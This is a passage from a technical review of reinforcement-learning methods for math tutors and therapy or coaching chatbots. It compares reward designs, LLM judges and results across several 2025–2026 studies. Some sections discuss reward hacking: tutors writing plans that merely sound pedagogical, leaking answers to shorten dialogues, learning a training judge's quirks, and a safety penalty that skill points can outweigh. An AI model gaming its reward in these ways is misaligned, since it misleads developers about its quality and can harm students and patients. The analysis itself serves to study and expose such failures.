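| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88% | 49% | 6% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 84% | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 87% | 4% | 37% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation | 77% | 10% | 64% | 58% |
| TutorRL, $\lambda = 0.75$ | 79% | 4% | 48% | 70% |
| TutorRL, $\lambda = 1.25$ | 83% | 5% | 57% | 72% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in solving math problems, almost never wrote a better message than the teacher. Macina, Daheim and their coauthors concluded that skill at math doesn't translate directly into skill at teaching, and that specializing a model in one tends to make it worse at the other. Instructions alone, without any training, raised GPT-4o's win rate from 50 to 82 percent.

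Training raised TutorRL's win rates but did not improve its understanding of students' mistakes. It still got nearly every problem wrong after reading a wrong attempt, and it was slightly worse than the untrained model at locating a student's first error. The reward does not require a diagnosis, and a tutor can often avoid making one by asking the student to explain the next step.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report that TutorRL preserved the model's general abilities. The hard version lost 0.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 0.7 on the math word problems of GSM8K, and 1.8 on the harder problems of MATH500. Training by imitation did more damage, lowering scores by 7 points on GSM8K and 9 on MATH500. But the loss from reinforcement learning depended on the run. On MathTutorBench's problem-solving task, which also uses GSM8K, the $\lambda = 0.75$ tutor dropped from 87 to 79 percent.

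### Rewarding the tutor's private reasoning

TutorRL's tutors could also plan in text that the student never saw. With planning, the gain fell from 21.2 to 17.0 points at $\lambda = 1.5$ but rose from 12.6 to 20.5 in the hard version. The reward covered the format of the plans but not their quality.

Lee, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically*, added a score for quality in a system called PedagogicalRL-Thinking. They kept the same simulated student and most of TutorRL's reward, but had GPT-4o-mini rate the tutor's private reasoning from 0 to 1. It looked for appropriate teaching, planning and attention to the student's understanding. The reward became:

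$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + 0.75\,(r_{\text{ped}} - 1) + 0.3\,(r_{\text{think}} - 0.6)$$

Reasoning rated 0.9 adds 0.09 and reasoning rated 0.3 subtracts 0.09, so a rejection still matters far more. Some versions also had a prompt based on the mathematician George Polya's four steps for solving problems: understand the problem, make a plan, carry it out and look back.

| Tutor | Gain | Leakage | Helpful |
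|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 28.1 | 18.0% | 73.0% |
| Ordinary prompt, reasoning rewarded | 28.4 | 18.2% | 76.4% |
| Polya prompt | 27.5 | 21.4% | 76.6% |
| Polya prompt, reasoning rewarded | 29.4 | 17.2% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with the Polya prompt, no tutor training | 39.0 | 11.0% | 82.0% |

The Polya prompt increased leakage. Rewarding the reasoning as well then cut leakage by a fifth, which Lee and colleagues emphasize, but that was only slightly more than the prompt had added. Compared with the ordinary tutor in the first row, the full system leaked 0.8 points less and gained 1.3 points more, differences that could easily be due to chance on 500 problems.

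They also say thinking more than doubled the gain, from 12.0 points to 28.1. But the tutor without thinking was a different model, and they list no reward for it in their results. Its gain and leakage nearly match those of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B in the TutorRL study. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of thinking from the effects of a newer model and of training.

GPT-4o-mini judged leakage and helpfulness in both training and testing, so those two columns may partly reflect its biases. The gain hardly changed, and it doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgments because it is measured by checking the student's answers.

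Because a judge can only assess how the reasoning reads, the tutor may learn to write plans that sound like a teacher's without changing much of what it tells the student. The wording changed slightly, with trial-and-error passages falling from 1.7 to 0.8 percent of the reasoning under the Polya prompt.

The trained tutors also scored about 54 percent on a test of teachers' decisions, up from 16 percent for the original model. The version without rewarded reasoning improved just as much. Because the questions were multiple-choice, the 16 percent score suggests that the original model often failed to give a usable answer, so some of the improvement may come from following the format.

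### Simulating what follows each message

TutorRL gives every message in a dialogue the same credit. *Beyond Pedagogical Principles* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the effect of individual messages. At a given point in a dialogue, the tutor writes two replies. GPT-4o scores each reply for clarity, conciseness and Socratic guidance, meaning questions that lead students to work out the answer. The system then simulates two continuations of up to ten turns for each reply.

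The outcome score is higher when the student needs fewer turns to solve the problem. If a reply leads to a solution after 3 more turns in one simulation and 5 in another, its outcome score is −4, the negative of the average. A reply that leads to a solution after 8 and 10 more turns scores −9. The total reward is the rubric score plus $\lambda$ times the outcome score, and the reply with the higher total becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair. The researchers repeated this for two rounds, using new replies from the updated tutor. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B.

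| Tutor | Rubric score | Student solves the problem | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 52.7 | 75% | 3.5 |
| Socratic prompt | 68.1 | 38% | 7.7 |
| Imitation | 66.2 | 45% | 7.5 |
| TutorRL's method | 63.0 | 50% | 6.6 |
| Rubric and simulated outcome | 69.9 | 63% | 6.6 |

The Socratic prompt raised the rubric score but halved the student's success. Training on the rubric alone gave a similar result, with a score of 70.7 and a success rate of 40 percent. Adding the simulated outcome raised success to as much as 65 percent while the rubric score stayed above 68. In TutorRL's run without the solve rate, rewarding good teaching behavior also produced a tutor that didn't help much.

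Surprisingly, rewarding fewer turns worked better than rewarding success directly, which raised the success rate only to 54 percent. One likely reason is that with two continuations per reply, the success rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, so many replies tie, while fewer tie on the number of turns. However, rewarding fewer turns risks encouraging the tutor to give the student the answer, which also shortens the conversation, and only GPT-4o's rubric discourages this.

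GPT-4o assigned the rubric scores in both training and testing. The success rates depend less on GPT-4o, and they held up when Llama 3.1 8B replaced the simulated student used in training. With the new student, the tutor trained on both signals succeeded in 63 percent of dialogues, compared with 49 percent for the tutor trained by imitation.

### Scoring help by what the student knows

The right amount of help depends on what the student already knows, which TutorRL's judge had to infer from the dialogue. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave its judge a record of the student's knowledge.

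Their simulator lists the pieces of knowledge a problem requires and updates its record of how well the student has mastered each one after every turn. Each student also has a profile covering activeness, perseverance, comprehension, expression and attention. The simulator first decides what the student will do, such as attempt a step, ask for help or go off topic, and then writes the reply.

The judge uses this information to score the finished dialogue on eight dimensions: accuracy, leakage, completeness, cognitive load, Socratic guidance, adaptation to the student, emotional support, and encouraging the student to reflect. A direct explanation doesn't have to count as leakage if the student is still stuck after enough attempts. An unfinished dialogue scores 0 on all eight. PEARL's reward doesn't include a test of the student afterwards, so it depends entirely on the judge.

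If a system averages the eight scores, the dimensions that vary most have the most influence. PEARL instead computes a separate advantage for each dimension and averages the advantages. This invented example uses two dimensions and leaves out PEARL's length penalty.

| Dialogue | Leakage control | Guidance | Plain average | PEARL's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | +1 |
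| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |

A plain average puts A clearly above D. PEARL scores them equally, although D leaked the answer and guided the student only slightly better. The method keeps one dimension from dominating the others, but it can also let a small advantage on one dimension offset a serious fault on another.

PEARL limits this problem by rounding each dimension's score to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Scores of 0.52, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.48 all become 0.5, so the noise that GRPO would magnify disappears.

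Reinforcement learning initially lengthened the dialogues from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, perhaps because a longer dialogue gives the tutor more chances to satisfy the rubric. A length penalty later brought them back to 6.9. The penalty is only about 0.02 points for ten extra turns, but when dialogues otherwise have equal scores, dividing by the standard deviation turns this small difference into a full-sized advantage. The shorter dialogues scored higher on accuracy and lower on guidance and adaptation.

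Two judges scored the tutor before and after training. One was the training judge and the other was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Score out of 100 | Training judge, before | Training judge, after | Gemini, before | Gemini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 79.6 | 92.9 | 69.1 | 84.2 |
| Leakage control | 63.8 | 89.3 | 41.1 | 76.5 |
| Socratic guidance | 79.1 | 88.6 | 73.1 | 77.3 |
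| Encouraging reflection | 50.0 | 95.0 | 37.0 | 82.6 |

Gemini's scores were lower but showed just as large an improvement overall. On guidance, they showed less than half the improvement that the training judge's scores did, which may mean that the tutor had learned some of the training judge's quirks. Gemini isn't fully independent of the training judge, which learned from 803,000 examples labeled by Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model in the same family.

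In blind comparisons of whole dialogues, teachers preferred PEARL to its untrained base model 64 percent of the time and the base model 31 percent of the time; the rest were ties. They also preferred PEARL to two other tutoring models, but preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to PEARL.

The training judge agreed with teachers on 82 percent of another 300 pairs of dialogues. Agreement was 94 percent when Gemini's quality scores for the two dialogues were far apart but only 69 percent when they were close. Training compares eight attempts by the same tutor with the same student, so close comparisons are probably common. The MathTutorBench reward model agreed with the teachers only 51 percent of the time, close to chance, but it was built to score single messages rather than whole dialogues.

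PEARL's improvement also appeared with students from two older simulators, where the training judge's average score rose by 11 and 15 points. Human experts compared simulated replies with real students' replies and identified the real one 62 percent of the time for PEARL's simulator and 63 and 65 percent for the older ones. By this measure, the new simulator was only slightly more realistic.

A chess experiment in *StudentSim* (2026) suggests that the choice of simulator can matter. One tutor was rewarded through a simulator trained to behave like students, and another through GPT-5.4 playing the student. The first did better on all three measures in a human study, but its reward also included two scores for its explanations, so the simulator may not account for the whole difference.

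### A leakage penalty that may have backfired

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, moved from math to science questions from Chinese primary-school children, such as why the sky is blue. Their system, HeuristicEdu, scores each tutor message separately during training, but the researchers tested it in conversations of up to four rounds with a simulated child. The reward has three parts:

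$$R = 0.4\,R_{\text{cog}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{eng}} - 0.2\,R_{\text{dir}}$$

- $R_{\text{cog}}$ measures cognitive depth. A judge, Qwen-turbo, places the child's message and the tutor's reply on Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale from remembering to creating. The score is the difference divided by 5, so a level-4 reply to a level-2 question earns 0.4.
- $R_{\text{eng}}$ measures engagement. A model looks for wording that tends to draw follow-up questions from children, such as analogies and rhetorical questions.
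- $R_{\text{dir}}$ penalizes directness. It is the share of a question's key terms that the tutor introduces before the child does. If the terms are "photosynthesis" and "chlorophyll" and the child has already said "photosynthesis," a reply that uses both scores 0.5.

A test conversation counts as a success if the child states the target concept and the tutor never uses a key term.

| Tutor | Success | Leakage |
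|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with a Socratic prompt | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| After imitation | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| After imitation and the full reward | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| After imitation and the reward without $R_{\text{dir}}$ | 63.3% | 13.3% |

Dropping the penalty for leakage apparently reduced leakage. Wang and colleagues think the penalty discouraged scientific vocabulary in general, including words the tutor needed for good hints, and so conflicted with the reward for engaging language. But the test had only 30 questions, so the differences between the two versions, six successes and three leaks, could be chance.

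The same Qwen-turbo model judged cognitive depth during training and, during testing, whether the child had reached the concept. The leakage figures rely on the list of key terms, so they don't count a tutor that fully explains the scattering of light without naming it.

If the result is real, it is consistent with TutorRL, where removing the penalty raised leakage to 89.5 percent. TutorRL's remaining reward was the student's solve rate, which a tutor can easily raise by giving away the answer. HeuristicEdu's remaining rewards favor analogies and demanding questions, so a tutor gains little by stating the answer, with or without a penalty.

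## Therapy fidelity scales as rewards, late 2025 to mid-2026

TutorRL measured success by testing a simulated student after a lesson. Therapy has no equally quick test, because recovery takes weeks and a simulated client has no illness to recover from. Several developers of therapy chatbots have instead rewarded fidelity to a treatment method, measured with the scales that supervisors use to rate human therapists. TherapyGym, the most thoroughly tested of these systems, gives one score to a whole session. Three others train on single replies or on the private reasoning behind them.

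### TherapyGym's simulated sessions

Huang and colleagues built TherapyGym to train chatbots in cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT). A second language model plays a patient from a profile of the patient's history, core beliefs, automatic thoughts and ways of coping. One profile describes a man who feels worthless, loses confidence in his website project and looks for approval on social media. The patient is supposed to be hesitant and to reveal deeper concerns only gradually. The chatbot and the patient each write five messages, a length the researchers compare to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy.

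A judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then scores the session from 0 to 6 on each of the 11 items of the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. It also checks for four safety violations: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse, or serious problems with daily functioning.

To test the judge, the team's two practitioners, both coauthors, rated 116 sessions in which seven models played the therapist. The judge's ranking of the sessions correlated with the practitioners' at 0.56 on average, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement ranged from 0.30 for setting an agenda to 0.67 for collaboration and for strategy. On the 23 sessions that both practitioners rated, their rankings correlated at 0.58, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

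The reward uses nine of the 11 items. Huang and colleagues dropped guided discovery and the use of CBT techniques because the practitioners agreed too little about them. With so few sessions rated twice, that choice was partly luck. Interpersonal effectiveness stayed in with an agreement of 0.37, just above the cutoff of 0.35, and its margin of error was 0.33 in either direction. The reward for a session is:

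$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{9} \frac{s_i}{6} - 0.1\,v$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on item $i$ and $v$ is the number of safety violations, from 0 to 4. Training used GRPO with four sessions per patient. The main model, Qwen3-4B, trained on 17,920 sessions in under four and a half hours. The run cost about $700, more than 80 percent of it for the judge.

### The price of a safety violation

Under this formula, one more point on any skill adds 0.167, while a safety violation subtracts only 0.1. A chatbot that ignores a patient's crisis but assigns slightly better homework would therefore receive a higher reward than one that handles the crisis. Three extra skill points, out of a possible 54, would outweigh all four safety violations combined.

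Huang and colleagues tried penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 per violation. They rejected 0.2 and 1 because these often made the total reward negative early on and destabilized training. That explanation doesn't fit the formula, which adds the scores for the nine skills. The untrained model's scores total 1.42 and it commits 1.5 violations per session, so a penalty of 0.2 would leave an average reward of 1.12. The explanation would fit if the scores were averaged, and the caption of a training plot describes the reward as a weighted average.

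| | Skills added, as in the formula | Skills averaged |
|---|---|---|
| One more point on one skill | +0.167 | +0.019 |
| One safety violation | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Untrained model's average reward, penalty of 0.1 | 1.27 | 0.01 |
| Untrained model's average reward, penalty of 0.2 | 1.12 | −0.14 |
| Untrained model's average reward, penalty of 1 | −0.08 | −1.34 |

If the skills were averaged, a violation lowers the reward as much as losing 5.4 skill points, which is a much stricter rule. Anyone copying the method needs to know which version produced the results.

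A negative reward shouldn't cause trouble by itself either, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. A likelier problem with large penalties is the safety judge's false alarms. The judge caught 61 of the 71 violations that practitioners marked, but 68 of its 129 alarms were false. Huang and colleagues wanted a sensitive judge because missing a violation is worse than flagging a safe session. That makes sense for screening, where a person can check each alarm, but nobody checks them during training, so a heavier penalty also gives more weight to the false alarms.

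### What the trained therapist learned

The two practitioners rated 20 sessions by the untrained model and 20 by the trained one without knowing which was which. The table shows skills as a share of the maximum score and violations as a share of sessions.

| | Practitioners, before | Practitioners, after | Judge, before | Judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
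| Feedback | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Understanding | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Collaboration | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Pacing | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Focus | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Strategy for change | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Homework | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| **Average skill** | **0.15** | **0.57** | **0.16** | **0.59** |
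| Medical advice | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Abuse not addressed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Functioning not addressed | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Crisis not addressed | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Average violation rate** | **0.38** | **0.20** | **0.38** | **0.13** |

In the scale's own units, the practitioners' average rose from 0.9 to 3.4 out of 6, where 3 is satisfactory. Every skill improved by more than chance would likely explain. An outside clinician who rated 10 sessions of each kind also found a large gain, from 0.19 to 0.69.

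The average makes the safety results look more reassuring than they are. An average of 0.20 violations in each of four categories means 0.8 violations per session, down from 1.5. The practitioners found that the trained model still failed to address a crisis in about a fifth of sessions, twice the judge's estimate.

The untrained model mostly offers comfort, such as "You're not alone in feeling this way." The trained model is more likely to name a thinking error ("You're describing a pattern of catastrophizing") and suggest an exercise, such as writing down one observation a day. Guided discovery would instead help the patient notice the error. The judge's score for guided discovery still rose from 0.11 to 0.75, though the reward didn't include it. The model may have learned this skill along with the others, and in some sessions it asks patients for other explanations of a fear. But the judge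 scores all 11 items in one reading, so a good general impression could also raise every score.

Improving the model's CBT did not by itself make it safer, so the reward had to include safety. When Huang and colleagues removed the safety penalty, the average violation rate, as scored by the judge, was 0.43, slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.38. The penalty did not reduce skill in this experiment; the average skill score was 0.59 with it and 0.53 without it.

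### How much of the gain needed training

The untrained model's prompt stated only that it was a professional CBT therapist working online and should be colloquial and concise. Huang and colleagues compared GRPO with several other ways to improve on this baseline, using the same judge and the nine rewarded skills.

| Method | Average skill |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, original prompt | 0.23 |
| Imitating transcripts of human CBT therapists | 0.15 |
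| DPO on stored sessions | 0.34 |
| Automatically improved prompt, no training | 0.49 |
| GRPO | 0.59 |

A better prompt achieved nearly three quarters of GRPO's gain and scored higher on homework, at 0.34 compared with GRPO's 0.17. In a separate test with ten patients, GPT-5 scored 0.76 with a prompt alone. TherapyGym's main benefit may be bringing a small, cheap model up to a level that large models already reach without the training.

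DPO is the fairest comparison for GRPO because it used the same reward and about the same number of judged sessions. GRPO's lead of 0.25 over DPO adds to the evidence from TutorRL and PsyCoPref that models learn more from their own current conversations than from stored ones.

The gain also carried over to two patient simulators that the model had not trained with. In another test, the researchers inserted CBT terms into 320 sessions, more than tripling their number, and the judge's average score did not rise. This rules out gaming the judge simply by adding CBT terms, but not subtler methods.

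The judge also gave 110 good counseling sessions by humans an average score of 0.41, compared with 0.13 for 23 poor ones. Those sessions come from AnnoMI, a collection of motivational interviewing (MI) demonstrations, so the result suggests that the judge recognizes good counseling in general but is weak evidence that it can recognize good CBT.

### Why imitation lowered fidelity

Imitating real therapists made the TherapyGym model worse, and Tahir (2025), in *The Thinking Therapist*, found the same with acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which aims to change how people relate to difficult thoughts rather than remove them. Tahir had the language model Mistral-Large write 100 sessions, playing both therapist and patient. He then rated the sessions on scales of ACT fidelity and therapist empathy and kept the best 50, which contained 1,250 therapist replies.

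He trained Llama 3.2 3B on these replies in two ways. One was imitation, and the other was ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. ORPO keeps the imitation term and adds a comparison with a rejected reply:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the model's average probability per word, $y_w$ is the preferred reply, and $y_l$ is the rejected one. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2, the odds are 1 and 0.25, so the odds ratio is 4. Then $\sigma$ gives 0.8, and the comparison adds 0.22 to the loss when $\lambda$ is 1. If both replies were equally likely, it would add 0.69.

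The fidelity scale helped choose the transcripts and measured the results, but it didn't provide a score during training. ORPO compares single replies, but the tests used whole sessions of 25 turns with 150 simulated patients. The judge was a version of Mistral-Large tuned on human ratings. Tahir also trained and tested models that wrote out their reasoning before each reply.

| Llama 3.2 3B | Fidelity | Empathy | Fidelity with reasoning | Empathy with reasoning |
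|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 26.3 | 5.45 | 26.9 | 5.29 |
| Imitation | 22.1 | 4.72 | 24.8 | 5.07 |
| ORPO | 29.5 | 5.76 | 29.6 | 5.68 |

Tahir argues that ACT depends more on how the therapist responds than on what they say. With so few examples, the imitating model probably learned the surface content of the transcripts, while the comparisons taught the ORPO model which way of replying to prefer. The imitating model's fidelity also varied more from session to session, as expected if it was reusing phrases that only sometimes fit. The drop is more surprising because the judge, a version of the model that wrote the transcripts, might have favored imitations of its own style.

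However, the paper doesn't describe where the rejected replies came from. If they were obviously bad, ORPO's advantage may come mostly from learning to avoid obvious faults.

Reasoning helped only the imitating model. Fidelity and empathy scores were also correlated, at 0.84 to 0.87 for three of the fidelity subscales. Tahir notes that the same judge scored both, which may inflate the correlations.

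He had also planned to use GRPO with language-model judges as the reward, but gave up after training failed repeatedly. He blames the model's small size, the cost and the difficulty of creating a smooth reward. TherapyGym's method raised the average skill score of an even smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, from 0.09 to 0.29, so size can't be the whole explanation. The smoothness of the reward may matter more. GRPO learns nothing when all the responses to a prompt get the same reward, and this happens less often when the reward is the total of nine separate scores than when it is one overall verdict.

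### MIThinker: rewarding the counselor's private reasoning

Yang and colleagues train MIThinker, a 3-billion-parameter model that writes a private note before each counselor message. A larger model that they don't train, such as GPT-4o, uses the note to write the reply to the client. The note covers the client's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotion and trust, and includes a recommended strategy, such as a complex reflection or an open question.

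Counselors don't write down such thoughts, so the researchers reconstructed them. A language model read what a counselor said in a good AnnoMI session and wrote a thought that could have led to it. The thought went into the training data if GPT-4o's reply was closer to the counselor's with it than without it. Otherwise the model revised the thought, up to five times. This produced 31,444 thoughts for 2,322 replies.

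MIThinker first learned to imitate these thoughts and then trained with GRPO. The reward applies to a single turn and has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + \frac{m}{6} + R_{\text{reason}}$$

A note gets 1 point for covering every required topic. It gets another $m/6$ points, where $m$ is the number of its six assessments (five about the client and one strategy) that match the reconstructed thought. A general reward model then adds a score between 0 and 1 for how reasonable the note is. A complete note with four matches and a reasonableness score of 0.7 earns 2.37. Choosing the same strategy as the human counselor adds only 0.17, and the client's response to the eventual reply doesn't affect the reward.

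The table compares simulated sessions with the good human sessions in AnnoMI.

| Counselor | Reflections per question | Complex share of reflections | Open share of questions | MI-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.28 | 19% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4o with MIThinker, imitation only | 1.11 | 74% | 82% | 93% |
| GPT-4o with MIThinker, imitation and GRPO | 1.17 | 63% | 72% | 95% |
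| Llama 3 70B with MIThinker, imitation only | 1.04 | 76% | 88% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B with MIThinker, imitation and GRPO | 1.13 | 67% | 75% | 89% |
| Human counselors, good sessions | 1.28 | 51% | 52% | 82% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, which took GPT-4o from 0.28 reflections per question to 1.11. Reinforcement learning raised the ratio a little more but lowered the share of complex reflections by 9 to 11 percentage points. With GPT-4o, complex reflections per question fell from 0.82 to 0.74, while simple ones rose from 0.29 to 0.43.

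This change brings the model closer to good human counselors, who make about 0.66 complex and 0.62 simple reflections per question, though it would be a loss under a rule that more complex reflections are always better. The complex share of reflections also stays above the MITI's suggested threshold of 50 percent. The change probably occurs because the reward is higher for the strategy the human counselor chose at that point, and good counselors often choose a simple reflection. On real sessions kept out of training, GPT-4o's reply used the same strategy as the counselor's 44 percent of the time after GRPO, up from 40 percent before.

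Despite the similar counts, the model's sessions were rated lower than the human ones. On the MITI's four global ratings, as scored by GPT-4o, the GRPO version with GPT-4o got 3.07 to 3.17 out of 5, while human counselors in the good sessions got 3.88 to 4.19. Reinforcement learning changed the model's ratings by at most 0.11. The gap with human counselors is at least 0.8 points on every scale, though Yang and colleagues describe the ratings as comparable.

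With MIThinker, GPT-4o also brought out the simulated client's motivation to change in 47 percent of sessions, up from 32 percent. The paper reports no such figure for imitation alone, so the share of that gain due to reinforcement learning is unknown. In one case, experts preferred the notes of a general reasoning model because MIThinker's seemed too focused on moving the client to the next stage of change, a serious fault in motivational interviewing, which is meant to let clients find their own reasons to change.

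### A coach and a client that train against each other

TherapyGym's simulated patients stay the same while the therapist improves, so they may stop being a challenge. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a health coach and its simulated client together. Its system, DACT, rewards the client for saying things that lead the coach to score badly.

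GPT-5.4-mini, acting as the judge, scores each coach message from 1 to 5 on three MITI ratings: empathy, cultivating change talk and softening sustain talk. It first classifies the client's state, because a question about change may suit an interested client but not a distressed one. It then labels what each of the coach's sentences does before giving the scores.

These are turn-level scores, but a message also gets credit for what follows. At chosen points the coach writes three alternative messages, the client writes three answers to each, and the conversation continues to branch. The value of a message on each rating is its own score plus a discounted average of later scores:

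$$Q(n) = r(n) + \gamma \cdot \text{average of } Q \text{ over the next messages}$$

Client messages score 0 but still count as steps, so the discount applies twice between one coach message and the next. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9. A message that scores 3 and leads to coach messages averaging 5 is worth 3 + 0.81 × 5, or 7.05. A message that scores 4 and leads to coach messages averaging 3 is worth 6.43. The coach would learn to prefer the first message, despite its lower immediate score.

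In each DPO preference pair, the preferred message must score at least as well as the other on all three ratings and better on at least one. Long and colleagues chose this rule because they know of no clinical basis for weighting the ratings. It prevents trade-offs like the one TherapyGym's formula allows, where better homework can offset a missed crisis. However, the coach learns nothing directly from cases where the more empathetic message does less for progress toward change, which are often the hard ones.

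The client is trained on the same conversations with the preferences reversed. Over eight rounds, the share of emotional client turns rose from 13.5 to 82.5 percent. This increase partly reflects a weakness in the coach and partly the judge's rules. When the client is emotional, a coach who asks directly about change can score at most 2 for cultivating change talk, so the client can easily lower the coach's score by becoming emotional.

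Long and colleagues tested the coach, a 32-billion-parameter model, on that round-8 client and on three new clients played by GPT-5.4-mini. They compared it with GPT-5.5, which had the full scoring rubric in its prompt.

| | DACT | GPT-5.5 with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, round-8 client | 4.25 | 3.33 |
| Average score, three new clients | 4.24 | 4.21 |
| Sentences labeled as MI errors, all four clients | 0.3% | 12.5% |

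Nearly all of DACT's lead in the average score comes from the client it trained against. With the new clients, the two coaches are practically tied. But DACT makes far fewer of the errors the judge looks for, such as unrequested advice and leading questions. With a resistant new client, the judge labeled a quarter of GPT-5.5's sentences as errors but gave it an average score of 3.79, close to DACT's 3.88. Either the errors were minor or the scores don't penalize them much.

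The researchers also trained a coach with a client that didn't change. This coach stopped improving early and scored 3.10 with the round-8 client, compared with 4.25 for the DACT coach. This supports the idea that a coach needs harder clients as it improves. But only the DACT coach had trained with the round-8 client, so the comparison overstates its advantage with clients new to both coaches.

### How well judges agree with clinicians

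All four systems rely on a language model's judgment at some stage, and as with PEARL's judge, outputs of similar quality are probably the hardest to compare. TherapyGym's correlation of 0.56 came from sessions by seven therapist models of very different quality, whereas GRPO compares sessions from a single model with each other.

Long and colleagues saw judging get harder during training. An MI practitioner ranked 20 of the judge's preference pairs from each of four training rounds, and agreed with the judge on 90 percent in round 3, 80 percent in round 6, 65 percent in round 9 and 75 percent in round 12. Early in training, one of the two messages often contained a plain mistake, but later both were usually competent. Some of the decline could be chance. The researchers had also picked the pairs with the largest differences in score, so agreement on ordinary pairs is probably lower.

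Long sessions are also hard to judge. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on 60-minute CBT sessions with people who had psychosis or a related illness. Supervisors had answered 60 yes-or-no questions about each of 30 sessions, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.71. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5. It did best when it answered a few questions at a time and quoted evidence before each answer. When it answered first and explained afterwards, its accuracy was 0.67. TherapyGym's judge answers all 15 questions about a session at once, although its sessions are much shorter.

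Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two language-model judges rated how far replies soothed, reframed or endorsed what a user had said. Their chance-corrected agreement with the average of two experts was between 0.63 and 0.72. But when experts in *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026) chose which CBT reply they preferred, their agreement with one another was close to chance, at 0.12 or less. Clinicians seem to agree much better on whether a reply does a specific thing than on which reply is best, which favors rubrics with narrow, observable items.

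Even a judge that ranks sessions correctly can be too generous or too strict. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) therefore measures separately whether a judge ranks replies in the same order as clinicians, whether its scores match theirs, and how lenient it is. GRPO depends mostly on the order of the scores, but published results also depend on their level. Three judges scored the same TherapyGym sessions, and all scored the trained model higher. But their average scores for the untrained model were 0.19, 0.31 and 0.44, so how much it seemed to improve depended on the judge. The judges disagreed most about pacing, the item on which the two practitioners had agreed most. Claude gave the untrained model 0.19 for pacing and the trained model 0.62, while OpenAI's o3-mini gave them 0.88 and 0.87.

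## Punishing one counseling fault at a time: a July 2026 experiment

If training punishes only one counseling fault, the model may learn to commit the opposite one, even when the judge recognizes the punished fault reliably. Chen and colleagues tested this with clients who argue against change. In motivational interviewing, the counselor should then *roll with resistance*, which means reflecting the client's view and respecting their freedom to decide while keeping change in the conversation. The two opposite faults are to *confront* the client by arguing, warning or giving orders, and to *capitulate* by agreeing that there is no problem or changing the subject to keep the client comfortable.

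*Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) describes an experiment that forms part of the case against confrontation. Researchers randomly assigned problem drinkers to receive feedback in one of two styles. In one, counselors listened and drew out the clients' concerns. In the other, the same counselors tried to persuade them. Clients in the listening group voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance as those in the persuasion group. Clients who resisted more also drank more 6, 12 and 24 months later.

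The evidence against capitulation is less direct. In *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, questions covering both sides of taking medication brought out change talk from patients with schizophrenia 36 percent of the time and sustain talk 19 percent of the time. Questions only about not taking it didn't bring out more change talk than sustain talk. A counselor can apparently raise the case for change without arguing for it. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), some clinicians thought chatbots needed to validate clients, but one saw a problem when a chatbot "just keeps agreeing" without moving the conversation forward.

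### Two scales and four behaviors

Chen and colleagues score single replies on two scales based on the MITI.

| Score | Goal persistence | Relational attunement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agrees that change is unnecessary, or drops the topic | Argues, warns, or gives orders or unrequested advice |
| 1 | Drifts, with no link to the goal | Offers generic empathy that misses the client's point |
| 2 | Keeps the goal in the conversation | Accurately reflects what the client said |
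| 3 | Also opens a specific next step | Reflects the feeling underneath, or stresses the client's freedom to choose |

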